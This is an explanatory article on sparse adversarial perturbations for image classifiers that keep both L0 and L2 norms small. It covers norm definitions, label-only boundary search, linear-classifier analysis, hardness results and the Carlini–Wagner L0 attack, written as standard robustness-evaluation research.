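# Sparse adversarial perturbations with small L0 and L2 norms

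## Adversarial perturbations and two ways to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these changes most closely in image classification, where the input is a picture and the answer is a label such as "cat" or "truck". Two natural ways to measure a perturbation are to count how many of the numbers in the picture it changes and to calculate the overall size of the changes. Most attacks (procedures that search for adversarial perturbations) keep only one of these quantities low. Some change nearly every number by an amount too small to see, while others change a handful of numbers drastically. The methods described here aim to keep both quantities low.

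### Images, classifiers and decision boundaries

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and write the whole image as one list of n numbers, which makes it a point in n-dimensional space. Each number is one dimension of the input, so a colour pixel accounts for three.

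Researchers usually test adversarial perturbations on three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32, which gives 1,024 pixels and 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly rescale these to 224 × 224, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 dimensions.

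An image classifier is a function that assigns a label to each such point. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a neural network F turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The classifier then picks the class with the highest probability, C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ. This divides the input space into regions that share a label, and the surface where one region meets another is the decision boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe the boundary with a single function. If c* is the label of the original image, they define

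S(x′) = max over c ≠ c* of F(x′)_c − F(x′)_c*.

S is negative when the original label has the highest probability and positive when another class does. The boundary is the set of points where S = 0.

An adversarial perturbation δ is the difference x′ − x between an original image x and a changed version x′ on the wrong side of the boundary. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which is easier than producing one label chosen in advance, as a targeted attack must. Chen and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced perturbations with a median Euclidean size of 0.56 when untargeted and 2.53 when targeted, with 1,000 queries allowed per image.

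### Attacks as a measure of robustness

A model is robust if an adversary would have to change its inputs a great deal to get a wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for measuring this. First, someone may attack the system. Second, the gap between people and models on perturbed images measures how differently the two make decisions. Third, random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

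One common definition of robustness is the smallest distance from an image to any adversarial example, averaged over many images. Computing that minimum exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run an attack and record the distance it achieves. This gives an upper bound, and the true minimum may well be smaller. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial examples may still exist that the optimiser did not find, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

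Jung and Szyller (2026) write in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that attacks remain the standard way to evaluate defences without a formal guarantee, but they argue that averaging the results hides the weakest cases. They gave 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set wrong labels, trained a defended network on it, and searched for perturbations that would restore the original labels. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, compared with 36.82% for a conventional attack on ordinary images with the same limit on perturbation size.

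The choice of distance affects which weaknesses a test can find. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that most attacks bound the size of the change and few bound the number of changed values, so weaknesses to changes in only a few values can go untested.

### The L0, L2 and L∞ norms

Three measures of a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) dominate the literature:

- The L0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of dimensions i for which δᵢ ≠ 0.
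- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is the Euclidean length.
- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), is the largest single change.

For an input with five dimensions, the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, because two of its entries differ from zero. Its L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L∞ norm is 0.4. The support of the perturbation is the set of dimensions it changes, here the first and the third. Doubling every entry raises the L2 norm to 1.0 and the L∞ norm to 0.8 but leaves the L0 norm at 2. A true norm would double too, so mathematicians call L0 a pseudo-norm. L0 also changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow. Finding the smallest possible support is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

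The L0 and L2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01. The L0 norm is 3,072, the maximum, while the L2 norm is 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, only three dimensions change, each by 1, so the L0 norm is 3 and the L2 norm is √3 ≈ 1.73. The first perturbation, which is dense, changes 1,024 times as many dimensions as the second, which is sparse, but its L2 norm is only about a third as large.

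Real attacks show the same pattern. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran two of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, one designed to minimise L2 and the other L0, on 100 images from each dataset. Both attacks used the same rule for choosing the target label.

| Dataset | Norm the attack minimises | Pixels changed | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 44.0% | 2.866 | 0.656 |
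| MNIST | L0 | 4.7% | 4.538 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 76.8% | 0.288 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 1.9% | 2.103 | 0.650 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 32.3% | 0.666 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 0.3% | 6.825 | 0.898 |

On CIFAR-10, the L0 attack changed about a fortieth as many pixels as the L2 attack, but its perturbations had seven times the L2 norm. The L2 attack also left many pixels unchanged, especially on ImageNet, although its objective does not reward this.

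L2 norms are comparable only when the value scale and image size match. All the figures above assume values between 0 and 1, and they would be 255 times as large on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. A given L2 norm, spread evenly, also changes each value less in a larger image. For example, a norm of 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009 in a CIFAR-10 image but by about 0.0013 in an ImageNet image.

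### Counting pixels and counting channels

Researchers disagree on what the L0 norm should count in colour images. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which any of the three colour values has changed. They do not regard a measure as meaningful if it lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another. Croce and Hein (2019) give a formula for the same count in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Cinà and colleagues instead count each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change. The L0 tests in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also perturb each colour channel separately.

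If a perturbation changes P pixels and D dimensions of a colour image, then D lies between P and 3P. For example, changing 30 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image in all three channels changes 90 dimensions. Both counts are 2.9% of their totals (30/1,024 and 90/3,072). Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) note this equivalence in *RLGPA*. It holds whenever the channels share one mask. If the perturbation changes only the red values of those 30 pixels, it still changes 2.9% of pixels but only 1.0% of dimensions. A report of "1% sparsity" on CIFAR-10 in channel units therefore means about 30 changed values in 10 to 30 pixels.

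Some papers leave it unclear whether L0 counts pixels or individual channel values. In *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) sum over all dimensions of the input in their L0 formula, but call each entry a pixel and report the percentage of pixels left unattacked. The two counts are the same for greyscale MNIST images but can differ by a factor of up to three for colour images.

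### What the attacker can see

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can use gradients to compute, for every input dimension at once, how fast a small change would raise or lower the probability of a class. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the output probabilities, but can still change a pixel slightly and check whether the probability of the correct class falls. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the model returns only the most probable class.

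A single label query shows only whether a particular image is adversarial. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the difficulty as optimising a step function. Almost any small change to the image leaves the label the same, so the attacker cannot tell which direction lowers the function. This is especially awkward for sparse attacks. An attacker who returns one pixel to its original value and sees the same wrong label learns that changing that pixel was unnecessary given the other changes, but not how close the image now is to the decision boundary.

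Label-only attackers make up for the missing information with more queries, and most experiments cap the number. Chen and colleagues justify the cap by noting that online services limit the rate of requests (Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 a minute when they wrote) and may charge for each one, and that an operator can treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. They allowed 25,000 queries per image. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 experiments used limits from 1,000 to 160,000.

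The success rate depends on this budget and on a limit on the perturbation's size, so it is hard to interpret without both. In those experiments, an untargeted attack under the L2 norm generally counts as a success if it finds an adversarial perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3.0 on ImageNet before the queries run out.

### Finding the boundary with labels alone

The attacker can use labels to find efficiently where a given line crosses the decision boundary. The search starts from an adversarial image x′, which may be very different from the original image x. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original with random noise until the label changes; for a targeted one, they take any image of the target class. Every point on the line from x to x′ has the form x + α(x′ − x), with α = 0 at the original and α = 1 at the adversarial image. The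 attacker queries the midpoint. If it is adversarial, it replaces the far end of the interval; otherwise, it replaces the near end. The attacker then repeats the process on the remaining half.

Suppose the label changes at α = 0.3. The attacker first queries the point at 0.5, which is adversarial, then 0.25, which is not, then 0.375 and 0.3125, which both are. These four queries narrow the location of the change to between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten queries would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original line. The attacker keeps the upper end of the final interval, which is certain to be adversarial.

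Binary search finds a crossing, but it may not be the nearest one if the line enters and leaves the wrong region several times. To guard against this when they first measure the distance along a direction, Cheng and colleagues step outward from the original in small equal increments until the label changes, then run the binary search only inside the last step.

The search removes slack, the distance by which a perturbation overshoots the boundary, but it does not make the perturbation sparser. Moving along the line multiplies every entry by the same factor α, so the L2 norm shrinks in proportion while each nonzero entry remains nonzero. To reduce the L0 norm, an attacker has to choose which entries to set to exactly zero, which is called pruning.

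### Few changes and small changes together

The 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues states the joint aim most directly: find an adversarial example that changes the fewest pixels while also minimizing the L2 norm. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization (2021)* treats the two norms as separate objectives in one problem, using L0 to limit the number of changed pixels and L2 to reduce how much each one changes.

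Proponents of keeping both norms small criticise perturbations that are small in only one. They argue that sparse perturbations are easy to see. Croce and Hein observe that an attack with no limit on the size of each change usually gives the altered pixels a completely different colour from their surroundings, and they show an example in which changes to 0.04% of the pixels are plainly visible. *AutoAdversary* (2022) gives the same reason for limiting the magnitude of sparse perturbations. Large changes can also push pixel values outside the valid range. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested a sparse attack that ignored this constraint. It fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but when they clipped the values back into range, the rate fell to 13%.

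Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that many of the changes in a dense perturbation are useless, and that tiny changes spread over a whole image hold up poorly against defences such as ordinary image processing. Croce and Hein consider it unrealistic that anything outside a laboratory would slightly change every pixel and colour channel. Sparse changes have more obvious physical counterparts, such as dirt on a windscreen (Croce and Hein's example) or raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign (Modas and colleagues'). Zhou and colleagues added in 2026 that a real attacker may control only a small part of the input.

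## What dropping dimensions costs a linear classifier

An attacker who changes fewer dimensions usually has to change each of them more. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact effect on the perturbation's L2 norm. Neural networks are not linear, but their decision boundaries are often nearly flat close to an image, and the results of several experiments on networks roughly match the linear case.

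### The smallest perturbation on a given support

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each dimension by a fixed weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Positive scores mean one label and negative scores the other. Suppose the original image has a positive score m. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score, so the attacker needs w·δ ≤ −m. (A point exactly on the boundary counts here as a change of label.)

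By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation δ can change the score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Every successful perturbation therefore has an L2 norm of at least m/‖w‖. The perturbation −(m/‖w‖²)w has this norm and brings the score to zero. It changes each dimension in proportion to that dimension's weight, so it is dense unless many weights are zero.

If the attacker may change only the dimensions in a support S, the same argument gives a minimum L2 norm of m/‖w_S‖, where w_S is the weight vector with the entries outside S set to zero. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that also covers other norms. To minimize the L2 norm with k dimensions, the attacker should choose the k dimensions whose weights are largest in absolute value.

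A linear classifier with weights w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and an original score of m = 5 has ‖w‖ = √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has an L2 norm of m/‖w‖ = 1. The table compares the best and worst supports of each size.

| Dimensions changed | Sizes of the changes, best support | L2 norm, best support | L2 norm, worst support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
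| 3 | 0.83, 0.42, 0.42, 0 | 1.021 | 1.667 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.118 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1.250 | 5.000 |

If a perturbation changes only dimensions that hold a fraction q of the total squared weight, its minimum L2 norm is 1/√q times the dense minimum. The increase therefore depends on how unevenly the weights are distributed. Dropping the last dimension raises the minimum norm by 2%. The best single dimension to keep is the first, which holds 16/25 of the squared weight, and using it alone raises the minimum norm by 25%, since 1/√0.64 = 1.25.

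If all the weights have equal magnitude, any k of the n dimensions account for a fraction k/n of the weights' squared L2 norm, so perturbing only those k multiplies the minimum perturbation norm by √(n/k). An attacker who picks the k dimensions with the largest weights by magnitude never does worse than this, because those dimensions always account for at least k/n of the total. Keeping the best 1% of dimensions therefore multiplies the minimum norm by at most 10.

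The formula extends to several classes because the difference between two class scores is also linear. The attacker can calculate the minimum for each rival class and use the smallest.

### Supports chosen at random

An attacker who knows nothing about the weights might pick the support at random. Godfrey and colleagues observe that ‖w_S‖², averaged over all supports of size k, is exactly (k/n)‖w‖², so the minimum norm for a random support is typically about √(n/k) times the dense minimum. This estimate is rough when k is very small. In the example, it gives 2.0 for one dimension, while the four possible norms are 1.25, 2.5, 2.5 and 5.0. Over thousands of dimensions, the squared weight in a random support is usually close to its average, provided that a few weights don't dominate.

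Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved a similar law for random subspaces in *Robustness of classifiers*. The attacker draws k random directions and looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation among their linear combinations. This perturbation is dense, because each direction generally mixes all the dimensions, but the attacker still has k quantities to adjust, as with a support of size k. For a linear classifier, the minimum norm again grows by a factor of about √(n/k) with high probability.

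The law also holds for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. Curvature here is one divided by R, where R is the smallest radius found when the largest possible ball is fitted against each point of the boundary, on each side. The curvature times the distance from the image to the boundary must not exceed about 0.2 × k/n. With 1% of the dimensions, R must therefore be at least about 500 times that distance. An attacker with fewer dimensions needs a larger perturbation to reach the boundary, so the boundary must be flatter for the law to hold.

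Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 random images for each of four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. For subspaces with one hundredth of the full dimension, the law predicts a norm 10 times the dense minimum, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0 times. They found curvature too difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices of the boundaries looked almost flat, except where the regions of several classes meet.

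Godfrey and colleagues came closer to sparse attacks by including random sets of individual dimensions in their experiments. They attacked networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the result back inside a size limit. They plotted the success rate against the L2 limit for different values of k, the number of the n input dimensions that the attack could change. The curves nearly coincided once they multiplied each limit by √(k/n), so an attacker confined to a quarter of the dimensions needed about twice the limit for the same success rate.

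Under the L∞ norm the factor was k/n instead, so sparsity required a larger increase in the limit. An attacker who could change only a quarter of the dimensions needed four times the limit. Even so, in the ImageNet test with an L∞ limit, the success rate fell substantially only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

Sparse attacks usually change far less than 10% of the input, and choosing so few positions at random works poorly. On four ImageNet networks, Modas and colleagues compared their SparseFool attack with a baseline that picked a similar number of values at random and set each to 0 or 255. SparseFool fooled the networks every time, while the baseline succeeded on 9.6% to 18.2% of images. The baseline also chose the new values at random, so the gap does not come from the choice of positions alone.

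### Pruning and slack

The L2-optimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, so setting any of its nonzero entries to zero restores the original label. In the example, its changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 lower the score by 3.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Removing even the smallest change raises the score to 0.2, and the original label returns. The same happens with any classifier, linear or not, because removing a nonzero entry makes the perturbation shorter, and no perturbation shorter than the minimum can be adversarial.

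The attacker can drop dimensions by first enlarging the perturbation. Multiplying it by 1.3 gives changes of 1.04, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.26, with an L2 norm of 1.30. These changes lower the score by 6.5, which is 1.5 more than necessary. The third dimension contributes 1.04 of the 6.5 and the fourth contributes 0.26, so the attacker can drop both and still lower the score by 5.2. The norm falls to 1.163. Shrinking the two remaining changes until the input just reaches the boundary gives 1.00 and 0.50, with a norm of 1.118, the lowest possible for two dimensions.

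After multiplying the L2-optimal perturbation by a factor c, the attacker can drop dimensions that hold up to 1 − 1/c of the total squared weight. For c = 1.3 this limit is 23%, so the attacker can drop the last two dimensions, which hold 20%. Keeping only one dimension means dropping 36%, which requires c to be at least about 1.56.

Enlarging, pruning and shrinking the perturbation reduced its L0 norm from 4 to 2 but raised its L2 norm from 1.000 to 1.118. No pruning method could bring the L2 norm below 1.000, because this dense minimum is the smallest L2 norm of any adversarial perturbation, sparse or dense.

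A perturbation that is not L2-optimal leaves room to reduce both norms. Suppose the attacker changes all four dimensions by the same amount, as attacks that use only the sign of the gradient do. Each change must be 5/9 ≈ 0.556 to bring the score to zero, which gives an L2 norm of 1.111. If the attacker drops the fourth dimension, the other three changes must grow to 5/8 = 0.625, but the L2 norm falls to 1.083. Both norms fall because the original perturbation changed the fourth dimension too much for how little it contributed. Dropping the third dimension as well raises the L2 norm to 1.179.

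*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of pruning in a white-box attack. The attack first adds pixels with large gradients to the perturbation until the label changes. It then removes the pixel with the smallest change and tries the remaining perturbation at several sizes, from small to large. It restores the pixel and marks it as necessary only if none of these perturbations is adversarial. When pixels could take any valid value, the attack altered a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool.

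### Ranking dimensions by size or by contribution

To prune well, the attacker needs to know which dimensions matter least. The attacker can rank them by the size of the change, |δᵢ|, or by their contribution to the score, |wᵢδᵢ|. For the L2-optimal perturbation of a linear classifier, the size is m|wᵢ|/‖w‖² and the contribution is mwᵢ²/‖w‖². Both increase with |wᵢ|, so the two rankings are the same. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore rank dimensions by size, which can be read directly from the perturbation, instead of estimating contributions from further queries.

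The two rankings can differ when pixel values reach their limits. Suppose the first dimension in the example, with weight 4, can change by only 0.3 before reaching its maximum. The smallest adversarial perturbation then changes the four dimensions by 0.30, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.42, with contributions of 1.20, 1.69, 1.69 and 0.42. The first dimension changes least, but the fourth contributes least. If the attacker drops the first and readjusts the rest, the minimum norm rises from 1.30 to 1.67, and two values have to change by 1.11, which is more than the range from 0 to 1 allows. Dropping the fourth instead raises the norm only to 1.38.

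Limits also affect which support is smallest. To change as few dimensions as possible, the attacker should rank them by weight multiplied by how far each can move. SparseFool treats the boundary as flat and takes dimensions in order of weight alone, moving each as far as necessary or until it reaches its limit. This keeps the sum of the absolute changes low but can use more dimensions than necessary. For instance, with the same limit of 0.3 on the first dimension and an original score of 2, it would change the first dimension by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, although changing only the second, by 1.0, would be enough.

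When the boundary is curved, an attacker who ranks dimensions by the size of their changes can drop the wrong one. Suppose that changes a and b to two dimensions reduce a score of 1 to 1 − a² − 1.1b. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has a ≈ 0.63 and b = 0.55. The first dimension changes more, but it lowers the score by only about 0.40, while the second lowers it by about 0.60. Changing only the first would require a change of 1.00, and changing only the second would require 0.91, so ranking by size would drop the wrong dimension. The effect of a dimension can also depend on which others have changed. For this reason, Dong and colleagues update all the selected pixels at every step instead of treating their effects as separate and additive.

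SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, deals with curvature by recalculating the flat approximation after each attempt and aiming beyond the estimated boundary. Aiming farther makes the attack faster and more reliable, but the perturbation less sparse. Even so, an attack that relies on this approximation can miss much smaller supports. On one CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, compared with 0.15% for the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search. The one-pixel attack took about 100 seconds per image and SparseFool about a third of a second.

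### What the NP-hardness proofs cover

Papers on sparse attacks often describe finding the smallest support as NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Can an attacker change this label by altering at most k dimensions?" is in NP because a computer can quickly count the changes in a proposed answer and run the classifier on it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and no such method exists unless P = NP.

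Some of the papers that make this claim do not prove it for classifiers. Modas and colleagues cite work on sparse approximation and on optimisation with an L0 penalty. Dong and colleagues give neither a proof nor a reference. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) contains a theorem about L0 under the heading "Proof of NP-hardness", but its argument only counts the steps in a grid search, which does not rule out a faster method.

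*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for ReLU networks with inputs of 0 or 1, deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can change the label is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even with only a few layers. ReLU units replace negative values with zero. The same problem is easy for a linear classifier, because the attacker can calculate how much each flip would help and flip the k most helpful inputs.

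Their proof converts vertex cover, a known NP-hard problem, into an attack. The problem is to find the fewest nodes in a graph that touch every edge. One can build a network with an input for each node, all initially 0, whose label changes only when every edge has at least one end switched to 1. The smallest set of flips that changes the label is then the smallest vertex cover. Of these results, this one is the closest to the claim about sparse attacks on networks, although it concerns binary inputs and ordinary pixel values have many levels.

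The L2 problem is hard for networks too. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that finding an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete for ReLU networks under every L_p norm with p above zero, which includes L2 but not L0. Their proof, like that of Barceló and colleagues, uses specially built networks that may not resemble trained ones. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they found that the best result from seven ordinary attacks overestimated the true minimum distance by only 2% to 5% on average. These measurements don't show how close attacks come to the smallest support.

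L0 is the easier norm for some other models. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies sums of decision stumps, each of which compares one input with a threshold. Under L0, the attacker only needs to calculate the largest possible effect of changing each input and sort the results. Under L2, the attacker must also divide a shared budget among the inputs, and the problem is NP-complete. Sorting is not enough for full decision trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) states a hardness theorem that includes L0 even for a restricted class of tree ensembles.

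### Redundant changes in attacks on networks

In a linear classifier, a sparse perturbation needs only a slightly larger L2 norm than a dense one when it covers the few dimensions that hold most of the squared weight. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, found a similar pattern in attacks on ImageNet networks. They divided each image into 13 × 13 pixel squares and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. They measured each square's importance by adding the resulting rise in the network's score for the true label to the fall in its score for the target label. They then discarded the least important squares, which together held up to 30% of the total importance, and ran the attack again on the rest.

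They tested four attacks on 5,000 images. IFGSM takes repeated steps using only the sign of the gradient, and C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, here with an L2 penalty. EAD adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, and Str favours perturbations concentrated in a few groups of pixels. The results were as follows for a ResNet, one of the two networks.

| Attack | Dimensions changed, before | Dimensions changed, after | L2 norm, before | L2 norm, after | Success rate, after |
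|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.625 | 1.870 | 96.7% |
| C&W | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.697 | 0.727 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.520 | 1.233 | 100% |
| Str | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.250 | 1.132 | 100% |

Dropping 92% of the dimensions that the C&W attack changed raised the perturbation's L2 norm by only 4%. By the √(n/k) rule, keeping the same number of dimensions at random would have raised the norm to about 3.6 times the original. In a linear classifier, a 4% increase would mean that the remaining 8% of dimensions held about 92% of the squared weight.

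For the other three attacks, both the L0 and L2 norms fell, as they did for the equal-sized perturbation in the linear example. Both could fall because the original perturbations were well above the L2 minimum. However, the largest single change in the IFGSM perturbations roughly doubled, from 0.017 to 0.035.

The C&W figures may overstate how many of the changes would matter in an ordinary image file. An L2 norm of 0.697 spread over 268,117 dimensions means a typical change of about 0.0013. Saving an image usually rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels, which would erase any change below about 0.0020 if the pixel started exactly on one of those levels. Many of the changes that Xu and colleagues removed could therefore have disappeared anyway when the image was saved.

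Xu and colleagues also compared the size of the perturbation in each square with the square's importance. The two correlated more strongly for C&W, EAD and Str than for IFGSM, which changes almost every dimension regardless of its importance. For the first three attacks, size is a reasonable guide to what to prune.

The importance scores covered both the true label and the target label. In another test, Xu and colleagues ignored the target label and confined the perturbation to the areas that most supported the true label, according to a heat map of the network's activity. When they used Str with this restriction to make a network classify a flatworm as a knot, the largest L2 norm in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2, because the restriction excluded areas where the original attack had built up evidence for "knot".

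## The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack: removing pixels by gradient

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 L0 attack uses gradients to find a small dense perturbation, then repeatedly removes the pixel that contributes least and lets the changes to the remaining pixels grow to compensate. Each round runs their L2 attack, which finds the smallest perturbation it can on the pixels still available. Later methods that find a perturbation and then prune it followed this approach.

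### The L2 attack

To make a network assign the target class t to an image x, the L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, 0).

Here Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i, the raw score that the network computes before it converts its scores to probabilities. The function f is positive while another class is ahead of the target and zero once the target has caught up. (The full version replaces the 0 with −κ, which makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0.)

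The constant c sets the weight given to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. The linear classifier used earlier has weights w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and an original score of 5. If c is below 0.4, the best perturbation is −(c/2)w, which lowers the score by 12.5c and stops short of the boundary. At c = 0.4 the perturbation reaches the boundary with an L2 norm of 1, the true minimum, and any larger c gives the same perturbation.

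In a neural network, a large c is harmful because the first steps of gradient descent then follow the direction that lowers f fastest, regardless of the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Versions based on probabilities did badly because a confident network's probabilities barely change near the original image. The attack therefore needs an enormous c to start (about a million, on average, for one version), and that value is far too large near the boundary. Logits work better because a single c can suit the whole path from the original image to its adversarial version. Along the straight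 line between the two, the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions where the gradient is zero and the search gets stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w_i for each value (unrelated to the classifier's weights) and set

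δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ.

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new value xᵢ + δᵢ stays between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel with value 0.8 starts at w ≈ 0.69, and raising w to 2 brings it to 0.98. At the end, the attack rounds each value to one of the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding spoils the adversarial example, the attack repairs it by adjusting one value at a time.

### The removal loop

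The L0 attack keeps a set of pixels that it may change, which at first contains the whole image. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels only.
2. At the resulting adversarial image, compute the gradient g = ∇f(x + δ).
3. Multiply each pixel's gradient by its change, gᵢδᵢ, to estimate how much that pixel has reduced f. Return the pixel with the smallest reduction to its original value and bar it from changing again.
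4. Start the next L2 attack from the solution just found, without the barred pixel.

In each round, the L0 attack starts with a very small c, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰. If the L2 attack fails, the loop ends and the attacker keeps the last adversarial image.

Carlini and Wagner write step 3 as choosing the pixel with the smallest gᵢδᵢ, which is misleading if read literally. A helpful change lowers f, so its product is negative, and the most useful pixel would have the smallest value. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the pixel with the smallest reduction in f.

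Carlini and Wagner found that, in networks, removing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, left perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels as removing the pixel with the smallest contribution.

In the linear example, the loop finds the best supports of four, three and two dimensions in turn. After each removal, the next L2 attack enlarges the remaining changes until the input reaches the boundary again, so the change to the first dimension grows from 0.80 to 0.83 and then to 1.00. A single dimension would have to change by 1.25, which the range from 0 to 1 does not allow, so the L2 attack fails and the loop returns the two-dimensional perturbation.

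The L2 norm rises from 1.000 to 1.118 as pixels are removed. With an exact L2 attack, it could never fall from one round to the next, because each removal leaves fewer perturbations to choose from. The L0 attack therefore accepts a larger L2 norm in exchange for sparsity, and it sets no limit on the increase. It stops only when changing the remaining pixels within their allowed range no longer produces an adversarial example. This explains why the L0 attack's perturbations had seven times the L2 norm of the L2 attack's in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Xu, Evans and Qi.

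The final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible, because the loop never readmits a pixel and so can't undo an early mistake. Carlini and Wagner call the set minimal but possibly not minimum.

### What the published code does

Removing one pixel at a time from an MNIST image until 16 remain takes 768 rounds. Starting each round from the previous solution saves much of the work, and Carlini's (2016) released program, *l0_attack.py*, takes further shortcuts. It can remove several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number currently changed, or nine when all 784 pixels have changed and three when 100 have. By default, it also keeps the value of c from the previous round instead of resetting it to a small one.

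By default, the code ends each L2 attack at the first image that gets the target label. If the image is still adversarial after a removal, the code keeps it without readjusting the other pixels. This saves time, but the final L2 norm can be higher than the chosen pixels require.

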